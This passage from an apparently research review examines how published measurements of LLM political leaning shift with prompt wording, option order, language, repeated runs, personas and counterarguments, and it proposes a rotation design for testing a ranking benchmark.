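Sakhawat and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave seven models the compass and two other questionnaires with ten different opening lines, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition:". Differences between models explained 90% to 98% of the variance on the five scales in their main results, and the opening line explained less than 2%. (An appendix adds a scale for attitudes to authority, on which models explained only 73%.)

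The two studies varied different things. Sakhawat and colleagues changed one line and kept the language, the answer options and the propositions themselves the same. Their measure is also a share, which depends on how far apart the models are:

share due to model = variance between models / total variance.

We can use the published averages to check how much this matters. Of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on economics, and the other six scored between −2.5 and −6.3. The last row below adds a hypothetical language effect of 0.7 points (a variance of 0.49), similar to the effects Debevc and colleagues found.

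| Economic coordinate | All seven models | Without Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 8.37 | 1.50 |
| Average variance across opening lines | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Share due to model | 99% | 96% |
| Share with a language effect added | 94% | 73% |

The effect of the opening line remains small without the outlier, since the share stays at 96%. But variation of 0.7 points can look negligible or substantial depending on which models are compared. A high share also doesn't guarantee that models stay in the same order. Llama 4 Maverick averaged −3.99 and a Qwen model −4.13, a difference of 0.14 points, and each model's score varied by more than that between opening lines.

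The ten opening lines may be too alike to show the full effect of wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged −6.3 on economics with an opening line and −5.3 in a separate round without one, yet its scores with the ten lines had a standard deviation of only 0.2. Adding a line may matter more than which line it is, unless Google changed the model between the two rounds.

Kamal and colleagues took their ten wordings from the same 2024 study that Sakhawat and colleagues used, and found that wording strongly affected economic scores. They tested each of four small models separately, so large differences between models could not hide the differences between wordings.

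Rewording the propositions has a bigger effect than rewording the request. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a program to translate the English compass into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 propositions. Four of their five models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on economics. Across all five models, answers to the two versions still had a correlation of 0.92, because small shifts in the same direction barely affect a correlation but add up in the coordinate. If each of the 18 economic answers moves right by a tenth of its range, the coordinate moves by 2 points. Some of the shift may come from changes in meaning, since the researchers report no human check of the double translation's accuracy.

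These wording effects are larger than the ones Aldahoul and colleagues and the PoliBias team found in overall positions estimated from survey items and parliamentary motions. Responses to the compass's short, provocative statements may be unusually sensitive to wording.

### Repeated runs and temperature

A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Sakhawat and colleagues gave each of 26 models the compass ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The standard deviation of the economic coordinate ranged from 0 for four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, to 0.9 for MiniMax-01. The models' average coordinates ranged from −6.5 to −0.4, so chance variation between runs can't explain most of the differences between models. Kamal and colleagues found that temperature and related settings also had little effect on the scores of small models.

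However, a model can answer consistently across runs and still be uncertain. At temperature 0, a model that gives "agree" a 51% probability and "disagree" 49% always answers "agree", but a tiny change in the prompt can make it always answer "disagree". Debevc and colleagues found that in their four largest models, lowering the temperature reduced the variation with a fixed prompt but increased the variation between prompts, so the total stayed about the same. The effect was strongest in the Qwen models.

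### The order of the options

To cancel the effects of option order, Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements of the options, reversing the answers, their labels, both or neither. A model that always picks the first option then picks "strongly disagree" half the time and "strongly agree" the other half, so its answers average out to the center.

In general, larger models handle reordering better than smaller ones, but this doesn't make them robust to rewording. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, measured how far the center of a model's scores moved after each kind of change, averaged over many personas:

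| Model | Options reordered (points) | Prompt reworded (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.23 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Rewording moved Llama 3.1 70B's measured leaning about eight times as far as changing the order of the options did, so a check of option order alone would have made the model look almost perfectly stable.

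### Languages and new versions

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the compass, four times each. They submitted every proposition separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. These are the average economic coordinates:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
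| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Every model is on the economic left in every language, but their order changes. Mistral Large is the furthest right of the five in English and the furthest left in Spanish. The rank correlation between the English and Spanish orders is 0, and between English and French it is 0.2. On both axes, four or five of the ten pairs of models swap places between English and another language. Some of these swaps mean little, because the three GPT models are within 0.07 points of one another in English. Mistral's move means more, because it is 1.7 points with a standard deviation of only 0.24 across the four runs.

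The table also shows that the choice of language can hide a change between versions. OpenAI's models stayed in the same place on economics over three generations when judged in English, but moved 6.6 points to the left from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 when judged in French. Changes can also be large in English. In the tests by Sakhawat and colleagues, Grok 4 averaged −0.4 on economics and Grok 4.1 Fast +3.0, although the prompts for the two models differed slightly. A published coordinate therefore applies only to the model version that was tested.

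Poor translation could explain the differences between languages, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with fresh machine translations of the English propositions. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few propositions, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. When they reworded all three versions, however, GPT-3.5's rightward shift of 2.1 points between English and Spanish disappeared, and new leftward shifts appeared for other models. A different questionnaire, from the website IDRlabs, also produced differences between languages, but often for different models. There is therefore good evidence that language affects the measured leaning, but little support for a rule such as "this model is more left-wing in Spanish".

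Debevc and colleagues found smaller language effects, probably in part because they averaged over many ways of asking in each language. With a single prompt per language, a quirk in one prompt's translation can look like an effect of the language. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues, which used 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in five Western European languages. It found very few significant differences between languages. Barmettler's Swiss referendum test found significant differences for only two of eight models.

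### Writing an answer before choosing

Debevc and colleagues also let the models write a free answer in English before choosing an option. They compared the results with those from multiple choice, using only 12 matched prompts per model. Ordinary written answers moved the coordinates 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points toward the libertarian end, though the uncertainty ranges included zero. When the Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, the shifts were 1.9 and 1.5 points.

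The comparison of Qwen with and without its reasoning mode used far more matched prompts. With reasoning on, the economic coordinate was 0.33 points further left, and the scores scattered over roughly half the area. The smaller scatter doesn't show that the reasoning scores are more accurate, because they cluster around a different point. The two modes also used different temperatures, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

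### Arguing with the model

A user who disagrees with a model may push back. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tests what happens next, using nine models and 24 issues, most of them international disputes such as the status of Crimea. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then changed the question in four ways:

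| Change | Stances that changed |
|---|---|
| Add an argument for the other side | 45 of 216 (21%) |
| Add arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| Reverse the question | 27 of 216 (13%) |
| Ask in a language of the region | 30 of 126 (24%) |

Of the 216 stances, 118 (55%) stayed the same under every change. The other figures are harder to interpret. The researchers used a temperature of 0.9, so some stances would probably have changed without any argument, and they didn't repeat identical prompts to measure this. Even the three original wordings produced opposite answers in 42 of the 216 cases. Some of the reversed questions also aren't real opposites. "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" became "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and a model can consistently answer yes to both.

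When a dispute involved two languages, the models had an extra chance to change stance, because a different answer in either language counted as a change. But they also contradicted themselves between the two languages in 18 of 49 such cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish, which testing only in English would not have revealed.

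Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers across the three wordings most often, and it also changed its stance in response to the most counterarguments (14 of 24). This fits the suggestion in *PReSS* that unstable stances are easier to shift. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since Grok-3-mini's answers varied with the wording on four issues but changed after only one counterargument. Resistance to counterarguments isn't always desirable, because a stable stance can be mistaken and a change of stance may be a response to a good argument. DeepSeek continued to deny human-rights violations in Xinjiang after the researchers supplied an argument to the contrary, while GPT-5 reversed its answer about what caused the Arab Spring after a brief objection.

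### Personas

Personas can change a model's score much more than rewording can. In the tests by Debevc and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on economics with no persona, +6.9 as a believer in laissez-faire and −7.4 as a Marxist. The smallest model's scores barely changed under any persona, because it wasn't responding to the content.

Bernardelle and colleagues gave seven models 200,000 invented personas, such as a historian from Ankara or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most personas had no stated ideology, and most scores were still left-libertarian. But the scores spread out, and more so in larger models. They covered 14% of the compass for Qwen2.5 7B and 37% for Qwen2.5 72B. A model's reported position can therefore change when a user mentions an occupation or a hobby, even if the user doesn't mention politics.

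The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each persona. The first label moved every model in the intended direction. Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.7 points to the right and 7.2 toward the authoritarian end. The second label moved the same model only 1.0 points to the left and 1.9 toward the libertarian end, but its average was already left-libertarian, so it had less room to move that way. The second label sometimes moved smaller models in the wrong direction. Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.8 points to the right on economics with the left-libertarian label, further than with the right-authoritarian one (1.6). It may have associated "libertarian" with free markets, as many Americans do.

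Debevc and colleagues found a related problem with authoritarian-left personas. Excluding the smallest model, about 74% of the economic answers went in the requested direction, but only 48% of the social ones did. The models almost never refused to answer. Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" by pointing to rehabilitation and the social causes of crime. A left-wing authoritarian could make that argument, but the compass counts any rejection of the proposition as libertarian. The test may therefore misclassify a persona that the model plays reasonably well.

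How a researcher conveys the persona also matters. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling a model in the system prompt to answer from the left or the right had little effect on most models, though it did affect Gemma 2 2B and two small GPT-5 models. Placing a few partisan questions and answers in the user's message worked better, and more examples produced larger shifts.

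When the researchers reversed the meaning of the test questions, most of the models shifted in the wrong direction. Suppose a model answers yes 30 times after left-wing examples and 50 times after right-wing ones. If yes means support for free markets, the model appears to have adapted as expected. If the counts stay the same when yes means opposition to free markets, the right-wing examples now appear to make the model oppose them more, but the examples have changed only how often it answers yes. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that similar questionnaires may have been in the models' training data, but a change in how often the models answer yes is a simpler explanation that would also fit. When their final experiment mixed both kinds of question, the small GPT-5 models still adapted as expected in all six languages tested, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. Yet the same Llama model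 moved 5.2 and 6.9 points under the "right-authoritarian" label in the study by Bernardelle and colleagues, so a model's resistance to one kind of persona prompt is poor evidence that its leaning is fixed.

### A stable score on the wrong scale

A repeatable score may still not measure what its label suggests. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the compass with two other questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values. All three placed the models in a similar left-to-right order on economics, with correlations above 0.9. The compass's social axis, which is meant to run from libertarian to authoritarian, had almost no correlation (0.03) with the SapplyValues scale for authority, but a correlation of 0.72 with the scale for cultural progressivism. A model's "libertarian" score on the compass may therefore mostly reflect liberal views on religion, sex and tradition.

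### Testing a ranking benchmark

The studies above all test questionnaires or direct questions, so their results may not apply to rankings. Paschalides and colleagues ran one relevant test on rankings, comparing prompts with and without the name of an ideology. They didn't check for order effects, which can change a ranking in more ways than a single choice because a ranking has 120 possible orders.

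Suppose a model ignores the content and returns the statements in the order it received them. The table shows its rank correlation with the left-to-right order when the researcher rotates the list:

| Order shown | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing, Conservative-Right | 1.0 |
| Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing, Conservative-Right, Progressive-Left | 0.0 |
| Center, Right-Wing, Conservative-Right, Progressive-Left, Left-Wing | −0.5 |
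| Right-Wing, Conservative-Right, Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center | −0.5 |
| Conservative-Right, Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.0 |

If the benchmark always showed the first order, this model would look perfectly progressive. Showing each list forward and backward would also bring the average to zero, but the Center statement would be in the middle both times, so a model that always favored the middle slot would look centrist. The five rotations cancel both habits because they put every statement in every slot once. Adding the reverse of each rotation would also vary which statement comes before which.

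The researcher should then compare the model's five rankings of the same statements. The average correlation between them is 1 for a model that always gives the same ranking, about 0 for one that ranks at random, and −0.25 for one that copies the order shown. This average can be computed without an answer key, and publishing it next to the leaning would keep readers from mistaking arbitrary rankings for political moderation.

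A researcher could test whether the model follows the instruction by asking it to put the statement it agrees with least first, which should reverse its earlier ranking. The statements also need alternative wordings, since all the current ones come from GPT-4o. To check the answer format, the researcher could present the same statements two at a time and compare the choices with the ranking. Translations are less urgent because the statements concern American politics, but they would be necessary before applying the results to users who write in Spanish.

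The results should cover each level of stability separately. For single answers, a useful figure is how many of the ten pairs of statements in each list swap order when only the presentation changes. For a model's overall leaning, it is the average rank of the statements from each political position, with a margin of error. For comparisons between models, it is how often one model stays to the left of another across presentations.

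Testing every combination of 1,275 quintuplets, five rotations, two directions and three wordings would take 38,250 requests per model. Drawing a few hundred combinations at random, as Debevc and colleagues did, would take far fewer requests and still show which changes matter most.
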